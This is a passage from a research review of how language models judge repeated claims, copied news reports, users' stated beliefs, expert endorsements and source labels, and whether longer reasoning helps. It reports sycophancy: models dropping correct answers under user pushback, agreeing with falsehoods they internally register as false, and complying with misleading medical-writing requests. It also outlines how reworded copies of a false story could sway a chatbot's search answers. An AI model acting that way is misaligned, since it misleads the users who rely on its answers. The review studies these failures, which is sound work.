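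The statements that Gemma rated lowest when new seem to have gained most from repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line to Gemma's ratings at the higher level of randomness. On that line, a statement rated 2 ("probably false") when new is rated about 3.6 when repeated, while one rated 6 is rated about 6.1. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.5, so repetition could make Gemma's ratings of true and false statements harder to tell apart, as well as shifting them towards "true". Some of this narrowing may be statistical, since unusually low averages tend to be higher when measured again. Separate results for true and false statements would settle the matter, but the study did not report them.

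The design also leaves the cause of the increase unclear. It compared statements that the model had seen five times with statements that it had never seen, so a single appearance might have had the same effect. The model had also acted on the repeated post. In one published example, it shared a post about women with unusual colour vision in two of the five feeds and then rated it "possibly true". A model that has just shared a claim may give it a higher rating, consistent with having shared it, which would be a different bias.

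### How human-like the effect is

Gemma and Qwen err in the same direction as people, but GPT-5-nano does not. The four models differ too much for the general statement that "language models show the illusory truth effect" to be right.

Even when repetition raises a model's truth ratings, as it does people's, the overall pattern differs. In the 2023 study, repetition raised people's truth ratings but did not change their other three ratings. It raised all four of Gemma's ratings. Gemma's increase for truth was about three times the human one as a share of the scale, though Gemma had seen the statement five times and people only once. Llama was closer to people in that only its truth ratings rose, but they rose very little. "Genuine" is therefore a generous description of Gemma's effect, which looks more like general familiarity with an additional increase for truth.

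These results do not show that fluency contributes to the effect. A model does have a rough counterpart to fluency, because it can usually predict a sentence more confidently when that sentence is already in the prompt. One could test whether the statements that gain most in predictability also gain most in rated truth. A model might instead infer from a post's reappearance in the feed that many users believe it.

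All four models are small: the three open ones have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano is a small member of its family. Size alone doesn't explain the results, as Llama is the largest of the open models and showed the weakest truth effect of the three. The models also differ in developer and training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these factors. Bouleimen and colleagues dropped three other models that didn't give usable ratings, including one that wrote out its reasoning at length. They suggest that safety training in larger commercial models may suppress human-like biases. The results are therefore weak evidence about the frontier models that people use to check news.

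The surrounding posts also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about a quarter of the variation, as much as differences between the statements. Researchers who test only one feed could easily mistake the influence of its other posts for an effect of repetition.

### When the repeated claim contradicts what the model knows

Most of the statements in these experiments were obscure or odd. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) instead repeated falsehoods about facts that models knew. They took trivia questions that each model had answered correctly, such as who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and put a false sentence before the question, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey". They called the resulting changes in a model's answers "knowledge drift".

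| False sentence appears | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked for the true answer | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.9% |
| Once | 92.1% | 93.4% | 35.9% |
| Twice | 75.9% | 85.3% | 23.1% |
| Ten times | 68.7% | 81.0% | 15.8% |

The figures are the share of correct answers. For GPT-4o, the second appearance lowered accuracy more than the first did, and more than the next eight combined. Bouleimen and colleagues describe GPT-4o as resilient to this kind of repetition, but its accuracy fell by 30 percentage points.

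Asking explicitly for the true answer roughly halved GPT-4o's drop in accuracy at ten repetitions. Part of the drop therefore probably came from the model inferring that a user who writes the same sentence ten times wants it used. "Knowledge drift" may be a misleading name for this, since the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters and the correct answer is available again in the next conversation. Models also became more certain of their wrong answers with repetition, so a system that flags only uncertain answers would miss many of them.

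Longer conversations can change a model's answers too, but usually because they add new material. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models for their positions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. This rose to 72.7% when the other model used factual information to persuade it.

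Reading had a smaller effect. Geng and colleagues gave models up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers and historical figures, then asked them about policies such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. When the models did their own web research instead, the figures were 10.8% and 1.7%.

The change did not seem to depend on particular passages. In a smaller test, Grok 4's position shifted in 90% of cases when it read conservative texts, and in 83% to 90% when up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to the question were blanked out. Geng and colleagues infer that a text's overall framing has an influence beyond its specific claims. Repetition may play some part, since a book repeats its outlook throughout, but the experiment can't separate it from tone or argument. Most of the questions also have no correct answer, so a model that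 changes its position on a moral dilemma after a debate hasn't necessarily made a mistake, unlike one that changes its answer about who directed a film because a sentence appeared twice.

### Copies and independent confirmation

Repetition is sometimes good evidence. If three reporters separately investigate a claim and all confirm it, a judge should believe it more than if only one had. Suppose each independent report is L times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. After k such reports, Bayes' rule gives

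posterior odds = prior odds × L^k

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and each independent report triples those odds. One report raises the probability to 43%, and three raise it to 87%. If two of the three are copies of the first, there is still only one independent report and the probability should stay at 43%, though it could be slightly higher if editors check stories before reprinting them. A judge who counts the copies as independent would arrive at 87%, which is far too confident.

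Metales and colleagues tested whether models make this mistake. They invented people and news outlets so that the models could rely only on the reports, then asked whether claims about these people were true. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
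|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 62 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 100 | 0 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the copies changed their response bias and not their discrimination. For Llama, the number of outlets mattered, but repetition alone had no effect. Fluency doesn't easily explain this, since the text was equally familiar either way. It seems more likely that Llama misjudged how many sources there were. Llama also accepted fewer claims with ten copies (44%) than with three (71%), whereas people's belief kept rising as copies were added.

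Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and its increase from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. But having to choose between true and false hid some of the effect. When Gemini could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies of that report and all of them after three differently worded reports. Different wording suggests that the reports are independent, but they could still share a source.

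Dividing a text into separate records can have a similar effect, even when nothing is copied. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models 160 words from one document, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text increased the models' preference for the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order stayed the same. A search tool that cuts a long article into several excerpts may therefore give the article extra weight by accident.

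Models are somewhat sensitive to whether sources share an origin. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ross and colleagues in which duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved models' answers to questions about fictional facts, while varied documents helped a lot. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that most models it tested were sensitive to at least some kinds of dependence between sources.

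### Copied false articles in search results

Someone could try to get a chatbot to say that Iceland pays immigrants to marry by publishing the story on one site and having others reprint or reword it. This would work only if the chatbot's search tool returned several versions and the model counted them as separate confirmations and repeated the story to the user.

Copying would not look unusual. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found a near-copy in another outlet for 18.9%. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or licensed content, so a model can't treat copying itself as a sign of deceit. Rewording the story would hide the connection between copies. The researchers' text-matching program detected 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 versions rewritten by three language models. Rewording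 could also make the story more convincing, because Gemini 2.5 Pro trusted differently worded reports more than identical ones.

There is less evidence about the search step. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that coordinated publication can influence which pages answer engines retrieve and endorse. The experiments with invented people tested the counting step, but used reports placed directly in the prompt. The choice of falsehood would also matter, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models more readily adopt an outside error if that answer is already plausible to them. None of these studies followed a copied article from publication through a live search engine to a frontier model's answer. An audit that finds a chatbot repeating false news can't fill this gap unless it also varies the number of copies.

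One defence is to show the model a single report from each group of copies. Metales and colleagues tested this with false claims inserted into a stream of 15,084 real articles. To catch rewritten versions, they added a second detector that compares the names in two reports. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. When the rewriting model added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims. The second detector recognised only 17% of real articles derived from a shared source, and neither detector can identify outlets that agree on a false story and each write their own version.

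Telling the model in a note that reports share a source is simpler but less dependable. The note stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from accepting any claims when the reports were identical, but the model still accepted 36% of claims when the wording differed. The note had little effect on Llama and phi4. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out that such warnings may also lead a model to give too little weight to reports that are not copies.

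## How models weigh speakers, users and sources

In the copying experiments, Llama accepted most false claims when three outlets carried them and none when a single outlet printed them three times. The words were the same, so the difference came from who seemed to be speaking. Trust in a speaker can go wrong when a judge believes people too readily in general, gives in to whoever is asking the question, or relies on a source or writing style that has little to do with whether the claim is true.

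### Believing by default

Truth bias is a tendency to take statements as true or honest. Psychologists usually measure it by showing people equal numbers of honest and deceptive messages and counting how often they answer "honest". A rate above 50% indicates truth bias. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 such judgements from people and from language models of the time. People answered "honest" 59% to 64% of the time, and the models 67% to 99%. A model that answers "honest" 99% of the time accepts practically every lie. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless the researchers asked it to judge honesty.

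A tendency to trust serves people well in ordinary life. Suppose 95 of every 100 messages someone receives are honest. If they believe everything, they are right 95% of the time. If they tried to sort the honest messages from the lies and were right only 50% to 53% of the time, like people in the 2024 study, they would wrongly doubt dozens of honest messages to catch two or three lies. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, explains this tendency through truth-default theory, which holds that most information is accurate enough to trust.

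The same habit does harm where lies are common, as they may be among the claims that reach a fact-checker.

The early rates no longer describe models in general. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave six models 200 hotel reviews, half by real guests and half invented, and asked whether each was truthful or deceptive. The table shows results for four of the models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates with the usual formulas.

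| Model | Genuine reviews called truthful | Fake reviews called truthful | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74% | 27% | 73.5% | 1.26 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 56% | 0.97 | −1.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 20% | 60.5% | 0.61 | +0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53% | 50% | 51.5% | 0.08 | −0.04 |

GPT-4.1 judged nearly every review genuine, as the early models had, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet called most of the reviews fake, including most of the genuine ones. So truth bias varies between language models. It also seems to be weaker on average in models that reason before they answer, according to *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025). A strong bias can also hide a model's ability to tell real reviews from fake ones. GPT-4.1 classified fewer reviews correctly than Claude, but it was better at telling the two kinds apart, and it would have scored about 69% with a neutral cut-off.

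### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy, since users are often right. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that three conditions must all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief; the model's answer moves towards it; and the answer becomes less well grounded as a result. A model is sycophantic if it drops its objection when a user writes "I'm sure Iceland pays people to marry". If the model had called the story true and the user pasted in the Danish embassy's denial, the model should change its answer, because the new answer would be better grounded.

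In Jittham's test, the user responded to each verdict on a hotel review by saying "I think you're wrong", stating the opposite view and asking the model to reconsider. All six models became less accurate, by 6.3 percentage points on average, from 60.4% to 54.2%.

The user contradicted every answer, including the wrong ones, and so was right about 40% of the time, although the study calls this false pressure. The models changed about a quarter of their answers. If they had picked which ones to change at random, accuracy would have fallen by about 5 points, so indiscriminate yielding could account for most of the loss. Jittham's separate count of which answers changed implies a fall of about 13 points, which doesn't match the accuracy figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the loss may not involve agreement with the user, because accuracy still fell by 3.5 points when the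 user expressed no opinion and only asked for three reasons on each side.

The pushback also led all six models to call more reviews truthful, by 11 percentage points on average. o3's acceptance of fake reviews rose from 27% to 45%, while its acceptance of genuine reviews rose only from 74% to 78%. The models gave way more readily to a user who vouched for a review than to one who doubted it, so sycophancy and truth bias together raised acceptance.

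Giving way to the user can be reasonable on a task this hard. If a model and a user each judge reviews correctly 60% of the time, and do so independently, the model's own impression gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of its answer, and the user's disagreement gives odds of 1.5 to 1 against. These cancel out, so the model should be undecided. A model that does little better than chance has hardly any knowledge to abandon, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether models abandon what they know. Testing that requires questions that the model answers well when nobody is pressing it to change its answer.

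### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) published *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* in *Nature*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warm versions of each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task.

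The warm models made more errors on all four tasks, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was 11.9 points when the user said they were sad but didn't suggest an answer, and 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The user's happiness or anger made no reliable difference to the gap.

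Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm replies were shorter on average, but controlling for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had similar effects, but they were weaker and less consistent.

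The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This suggests that most of them still had the knowledge but stopped using it reliably in conversation. This evidence is indirect because the standard tests asked different questions, and the knowledge test was multiple-choice while the others required free answers.

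Sycophancy explains only part of the increase in errors. Warm models made errors about 7 percentage points more often even when the user had stated no belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so training a model towards one moves it away from the other. GPT-4o's rewriting might also have softened some corrections, although it was told to preserve accuracy and the researchers checked a sample of 50 messages. Human approval is one source of sycophancy, but training these models to use a warmer tone increased it without rewarding them for agreeing.

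The models are from 2024, and companies may train for warmth more carefully, for instance with examples of friendly disagreement. The results show that a warmer tone can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that it has done so in every friendly chatbot.

### Does the model register the error?

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. The user's statement may have kept the model from recognising that this is false, or the model may have represented the statement internally as false and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026) argues for the second explanation in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, based on evidence from twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

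Pandey ranked each model's attention heads, the attention calculations it runs side by side, by how much their output changed when a user stated a wrong answer instead of a right one. A separate ranking used true and false statements on other subjects, with no user involved. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the median overlap was 67%. So the heads that respond to a user's mistake are largely the ones that respond to any false statement.

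Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on plain statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help the model resist mistaken users, but it can assess statements equally well without them. A similar test on Qwen3-8B is less informative because that model's accuracy stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false task.

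Training against sycophancy seems to change a model's behaviour but leave most of this mechanism in place. Meta built Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B from the same pretrained model but updated the later training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey removed the internal direction associated with sycophancy, agreement rose by 27 points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one, so the newer model's better behaviour may be fragile.

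"Know they're wrong" is a strong description of these results, because the rankings average over many prompts, including those where the model didn't agree with the user, which for Gemma was most of them. The signal could be strong in those cases and weak when the model did agree, which would make sycophancy partly a failure to detect the error. The tests also involved single exchanges with open models, so they don't cover long arguments or the leading commercial systems.

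Smaller models behaved differently in *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gave seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters multiple-choice exam questions in which the user stated a wrong answer. On average, the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. Wang and colleagues also checked which answer Llama 3.1 8B would give if it stopped at each successive layer. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model came to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer and moved towards the user's instead.

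In this case the user's opinion seems to prevent the right answer from emerging, whereas Pandey describes a model that detects the error but agrees anyway. Both could be true, because a model's internal activity could indicate that the user's claim is false even if the model hasn't settled on the right answer. The two studies also used different questions and looked at different parts of the model's activity. It is fairly clear that models can agree with falsehoods they would otherwise reject, but less clear what happens inside them when they do.

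### Why this doesn't look like overload

A suggestion like "I think the answer is London" adds only six words to a short question that the model can otherwise answer, which is hardly enough to overload it. Overload should also produce various wrong answers, but in these errors the model gives the answer that the user suggested.

A model could know the right answer and still fail to use it because it is overloaded, as hurried people do, and an extra sentence might distract it whatever the sentence's content. Prompts that place almost the same demand on the model but differ in social meaning provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues compared "I believe the right answer is B" with "They believe the right answer is B". The models agreed more often with the first-person version, although the two sentences are equally long and name the same wrong answer. It is hard to see how a shortage of capacity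 could explain the difference.

Models also go along with false premises to carry out a request. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five frontier models to write medical text that misrepresented equivalent drugs. The models had the knowledge to recognise that the requests made no sense, yet complied in up to 100% of cases. They refused much more often when the prompt allowed refusal and stressed recalling the facts. However, the instruction to recall facts might also have led them to process the request more thoroughly, so the improvement alone doesn't show whether they had complied out of deference or lack of effort.

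### False medical advice from a doctor or a forum

A model may trust other people's word too much, as well as the user's. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave 20 models false medical advice in more than 3.4 million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the material: 140 false claims from social media, simulated cases, and real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one invented recommendation. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

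Each claim appeared once with a neutral question and ten times with a fallacious framing, such as an appeal to authority. The figures below come from accounts by Science-Based Medicine and by Dennstädt in *Medical False Statements*.

| Material and framing | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All settings, neutral question | 32% |
| Discharge notes, neutral question | 46% |
| Social media, neutral question | 9% |
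| All settings, a senior doctor endorses the claim | 35% |
| All settings, ignoring the claim could have serious consequences | 34% |
| All settings, many people support the claim | about 12% |

The large difference is between the settings, but each setting had its own false claims, so the difference doesn't show that clinical language makes models more likely to accept misinformation. The social media claims included one about putting garlic in the rectum, while a typical invented recommendation in the clinical text was to avoid citrus fruit before a laboratory test. Many readers would find the citrus advice more believable in any style. To isolate the effect of style, an experimenter would have to write the same claims in both styles.

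Naming a senior doctor raised acceptance of misinformation by only three points overall and made no material difference to claims from social media, though most outlets presented the study much as Reuters did in its headline, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The wording of the question may also have contributed to the rise. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt is a request to look for incorrect information, while the version with the senior doctor is a question about whether the statement is correct.

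The appeal to popularity had a much larger effect, and it made the models less likely to accept claims. People tend to take wide agreement as a reason to believe, so the models differed from people here, although they resembled them in their response to authority. The study had no human participants, so this comparison relies on how people usually behave. Models may have learned that phrases like "many people say" often accompany false health claims. Most of the other framings also lowered acceptance or left it about the same.

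HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* notes that every prompt carried misinformation, so these percentages can't show whether a model can tell true advice from false or just tends to accept or reject advice in general. One medical model scored 0% by refusing to answer almost every question. The researchers propose training models on small sets of labelled falsehoods, but a test of that remedy would have the same problem. The models would probably accept less false advice, but they might simply have become more suspicious of all advice.

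GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that medically trained models did consistently worse than general ones.

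An expert's opinion had a much larger effect on newer models in a harder task. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested how well five models, including Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 200 cases. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65% with a neutral prompt. It fell to between 28.5% and 44% when the models were told that a radiologist favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. The odds of a sycophantic answer were nearly three times as high when the prompt attributed the wrong diagnosis to a radiologist as when it suggested the same diagnosis without a named expert.

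Geduk and colleagues left the models' extra reasoning features off and chose wrong diagnoses that a clinician might seriously consider. A model that is right about 60% of the time has good reason to listen to a specialist, so part of this deference was sensible even though it led to errors here. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement changed by at most 4.4 points when a user claimed to be a professor instead of a beginner. Their models were smaller and older, and barely distinguished internally between users of different expertise. A user's claim about their credentials may also be weaker evidence than a report of a specialist's opinion.

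### Labels that sway people more than models

In at least one task, a comment's stated source influences people much more than it influences models. For *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) recruited 505 Americans and showed each of them 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should keep to the tradition. Participants rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale. Depending on their group, they saw labels attributing the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or they saw no label.

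People gave fallacious comments an average score of 3.35 when the comments were labelled as written by a human, and 3.37 when they were labelled as written by a human with AI assistance. The averages were lower for comments labelled as written by an AI (2.53) or by an AI with human assistance (2.59), and for comments with no label (2.40). Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored much the same whatever the label. The human label therefore made people worse at telling sound comments from fallacious ones, narrowing the gap between their average scores from about 1.4 points with no label to about 0.5.

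Participants with either of these labels also spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes, which was three minutes less than the others. They had no time limit, so they seem to have been careless rather than overloaded. The label seems to have reassured them that they didn't need to look closely. A model has less opportunity to skim because it processes every token in full.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. The labels had a slight overall effect on their ratings, but no two labels differed reliably, and this held when Nahar and colleagues changed the prompts. The models were no better than people at judging logic, but unlike people, they didn't get worse when they saw an irrelevant label. Gemini separated sound from fallacious comments by 1.2 points and the other two by about 0.7, compared with roughly 1.4 for people who saw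 no label.

This doesn't contradict the medical studies, because the tasks and cues were different. A reader can find a fallacy in the text of a comment, so knowing who wrote it doesn't help. Judging a diagnosis or medical advice requires knowledge from outside the text, and an expert's opinion can substitute for knowledge the model lacks. The labels in the fallacy experiment also gave only the kind of author, with no indication of competence, whereas "a radiologist has stated" attributes a specific answer to an expert. A model may well ignore who wrote an argument but still accept its conclusion when an expert endorses it.

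### When a source is good evidence

It is reasonable to trust a source that is more likely to make a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. This depends on the source's motives as well as its competence. A hotel's owner knows the hotel better than any guest, but would praise it whether or not it was good, so the praise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind.

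In the fallacy experiment, the labels carried no useful information. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, and a human author does not make an argument more logical. Any influence of the labels was therefore an error. The source of medical advice, however, can indicate whether the advice is correct. Suppose that 99% of the recommendations in discharge notes are correct, compared with 60% of those on a health forum. Suppose also that a model is given the same odd advice from both sources, and that its medical knowledge counts against the advice by 20 to 1.

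| Where the advice appears | Prior odds that it is correct | Odds after using medical knowledge | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge note | 99 to 1 | 4.95 to 1 | 0.83 |
| Health forum | 1.5 to 1 | 0.075 to 1 | 0.07 |

The study by Omar and colleagues found a large difference between settings, but this is not in itself a sign of bias, because an unbiased judge would accept the advice in the note and reject it on the forum. That would be true even if the models had recognised the advice as odd in both settings.

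However, the models in that study were asked to check the text for errors. People are more likely to request a check when they suspect a mistake, so notes under review should contain more errors than other notes. If only 80% of the recommendations in such notes are correct, the prior odds are 4 to 1, and the same medical knowledge lowers the probability that a recommendation is correct to 0.17. A model that uses the same prior for notes under review as for other notes is using one that suits reading but not checking, and its behaviour could look exactly like excessive respect for doctors.

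None of these experiments varied how often a source was right, so they cannot show whether models place an appropriate amount of extra trust in reliable sources. Nahar and colleagues suggest a test with labels that carry useful information. In such a test, a model that ignored every label would also make mistakes.

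## Whether longer reasoning corrects the errors or defends them

Someone who believes a doubtful claim because a doctor made it may reconsider if given time to think. A model's reasoning effort is its closest equivalent to that time. Many current models let the user raise or lower it, so researchers can vary how much a model reasons, roughly as psychologists used deadlines to limit how long people could think.

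If an error comes from too little processing, more reasoning should reduce it. The model has more steps in which to recall a fact or notice a contradiction, so its discrimination (d′) should rise. If the error comes from a bias, more reasoning may not correct it, because every new step starts from the same lean towards one answer. The extra steps could also produce justifications for that answer. With or without these justifications, the lean (c) should persist, at least for the claims that the bias affects.

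The two predictions don't separate the causes perfectly. Longer reasoning usually won't supply a fact the model never learned, so an error that remains may reflect missing knowledge rather than bias. Reasoning also reduces some biases. In the experiments on syllogisms, believability influenced models' verdicts much less when the models wrote out their steps first.

### Intuitive mistakes that faded

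The early evidence seemed to favour the first prediction. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave models 150 new versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles and 50 questions based on false assumptions. For example, when asked where whales have their gills, GPT-3 answered that they are on the sides of the head, just behind the blowholes.

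GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the puzzles and went along with 72% of the false assumptions. Its answers to separate questions showed that it had the knowledge needed to spot every one of those false assumptions. It didn't use that knowledge, much like a person who reads a headline without stopping to think.

Telling GPT-3 to think step by step raised its correct answers on the puzzles only from 5.3% to 18%. On the questions with false assumptions, an instruction to think carefully and check for untrue assumptions raised correct answers from 26% to 58%. That instruction also told the model what to look for, so extra thought may explain only part of the improvement.

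GPT-4 answered 97% of the 200 questions correctly. Its few intuitive errors all came from missing a false assumption. Hagendorff and Fabi think OpenAI probably trained its newer models to work through problems in steps. But the newer models also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, including their training data, so comparing them can't show that reasoning made the difference.

### Reasoning models and fake reviews

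*Reasoning Isn't Enough* compared models trained to reason before answering with models that weren't. Eight models each judged 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, under three prompts. Six of the models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same company. In these pairs, the reasoning models called 59.3% of the reviews truthful on average, and the non-reasoning models called 71.0% truthful.

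The table shows the pairs separately. Its last two columns apply the usual formulas to the published rates, averaged over the three prompts.

| Model | Reviews called truthful | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 54.5% | 1.03 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 1.07 | −1.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 44.8% | 0.72 | +0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.8% | 0.49 | −0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 78.7% | 0.47 | −0.82 |
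| DeepSeek V3 | 55.3% | 0.12 | −0.13 |

The lower average for reasoning models comes from two of the three pairs. In the third, R1 labelled far more reviews truthful than V3 did. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model outside the pairs, labelled 88.5% of the reviews truthful.

The study proposes that reasoning slows a model down and so interrupts a habit of believing. The results for the OpenAI pair don't fit this explanation well. o3 was no better than GPT-4.1 at telling genuine reviews from fake ones, and its higher accuracy came entirely from a more neutral cut-off. The other two reasoning models were somewhat better at this than their partners, as the first prediction requires, but one was less trusting than its partner and the other was more trusting.

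Prompt wording could matter more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 66.5% of reviews truthful when asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, but only 29% when the prompt first mentioned that the text might be deceptive. That drop is about three times the average gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

The study's abstract describes reasoning models as still more truth-biased than people, which is only partly right. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, the source of the comparison, people judged 63.9% of messages honest with a neutral prompt and 59.3% when they knew that half were lies. The three reasoning models averaged 72.2% and 56.7% with the matching prompts, which is above the human rate in the first case and slightly below it in the second. The human figures cover other kinds of message as well as hotel reviews, so small differences mean little.

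### Changing the effort and little else

Varying the reasoning effort of a single model is a cleaner test than comparing two models from the same company, which also differ in other ways. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* did this with 30 of the paired management scenarios from the 2024 survey of 30 biases, five for each of six biases. The bias score was the change in the average answer from the neutral version to the version with the trigger, as a share of the answer scale. It was positive if the answer shifted in the same direction as it does in people.

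The experiment requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but these limits were a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens under the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. The limits had little effect on DeepSeek R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, and 79% of R1's answers exceeded the lowest limit. The analysis therefore used the number of tokens each model actually generated.

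The biases did not reliably shrink in any model as reasoning got longer. Reasoning models were also no less biased than their paired non-reasoning versions. Their bias scores were 0.031 higher on average, though the interval (−0.010 to 0.074) includes zero. Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. It moved answers by 16% of the scale, and more reasoning didn't weaken it.

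The other biases complicate the comparison with people. Framing, or describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss, moved answers by 34% of the scale in the opposite direction from the human effect. Where reasoning changed anything, it pushed answers slightly further from the human pattern. A model may have learned to resist a well-known bias and overcorrected, in which case longer reasoning would strengthen the overcorrection.

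These results cover fairly short reasoning, up to about 800 tokens for Claude and 3,400 for Qwen3, and with five scenarios per bias, only large effects would be detectable. The scenarios are also about management and don't involve judging whether a claim is true. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a model's biases come mostly from answering too quickly.

In a test closer to misinformation, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much a source sways a model depending on how the source presents its evidence, with the model's reasoning switched on and off. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B gave almost no weight to sources with an obviously bad method. But when the method was plausible, sources with impossible statistics swayed the models about as much as sources with valid ones. The difference was never more than 0.03 on the study's index of influence, with or without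 reasoning.

Extra reasoning should help models check whether figures can be right, and these models could presumably have done so. Reasoning made Claude Haiku harder for every kind of source to persuade, but no better at telling good figures from impossible ones.

Part of the explanation may be that a model's further reasoning isn't independent of its first attempt. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that two Qwen3 models tended to repeat their own errors when they answered again, kept their first answers while reasoning, and preferred longer reasoning when judging their own work. A method that intervened on only about 17% of questions beat full reasoning in 12 of 14 comparisons.

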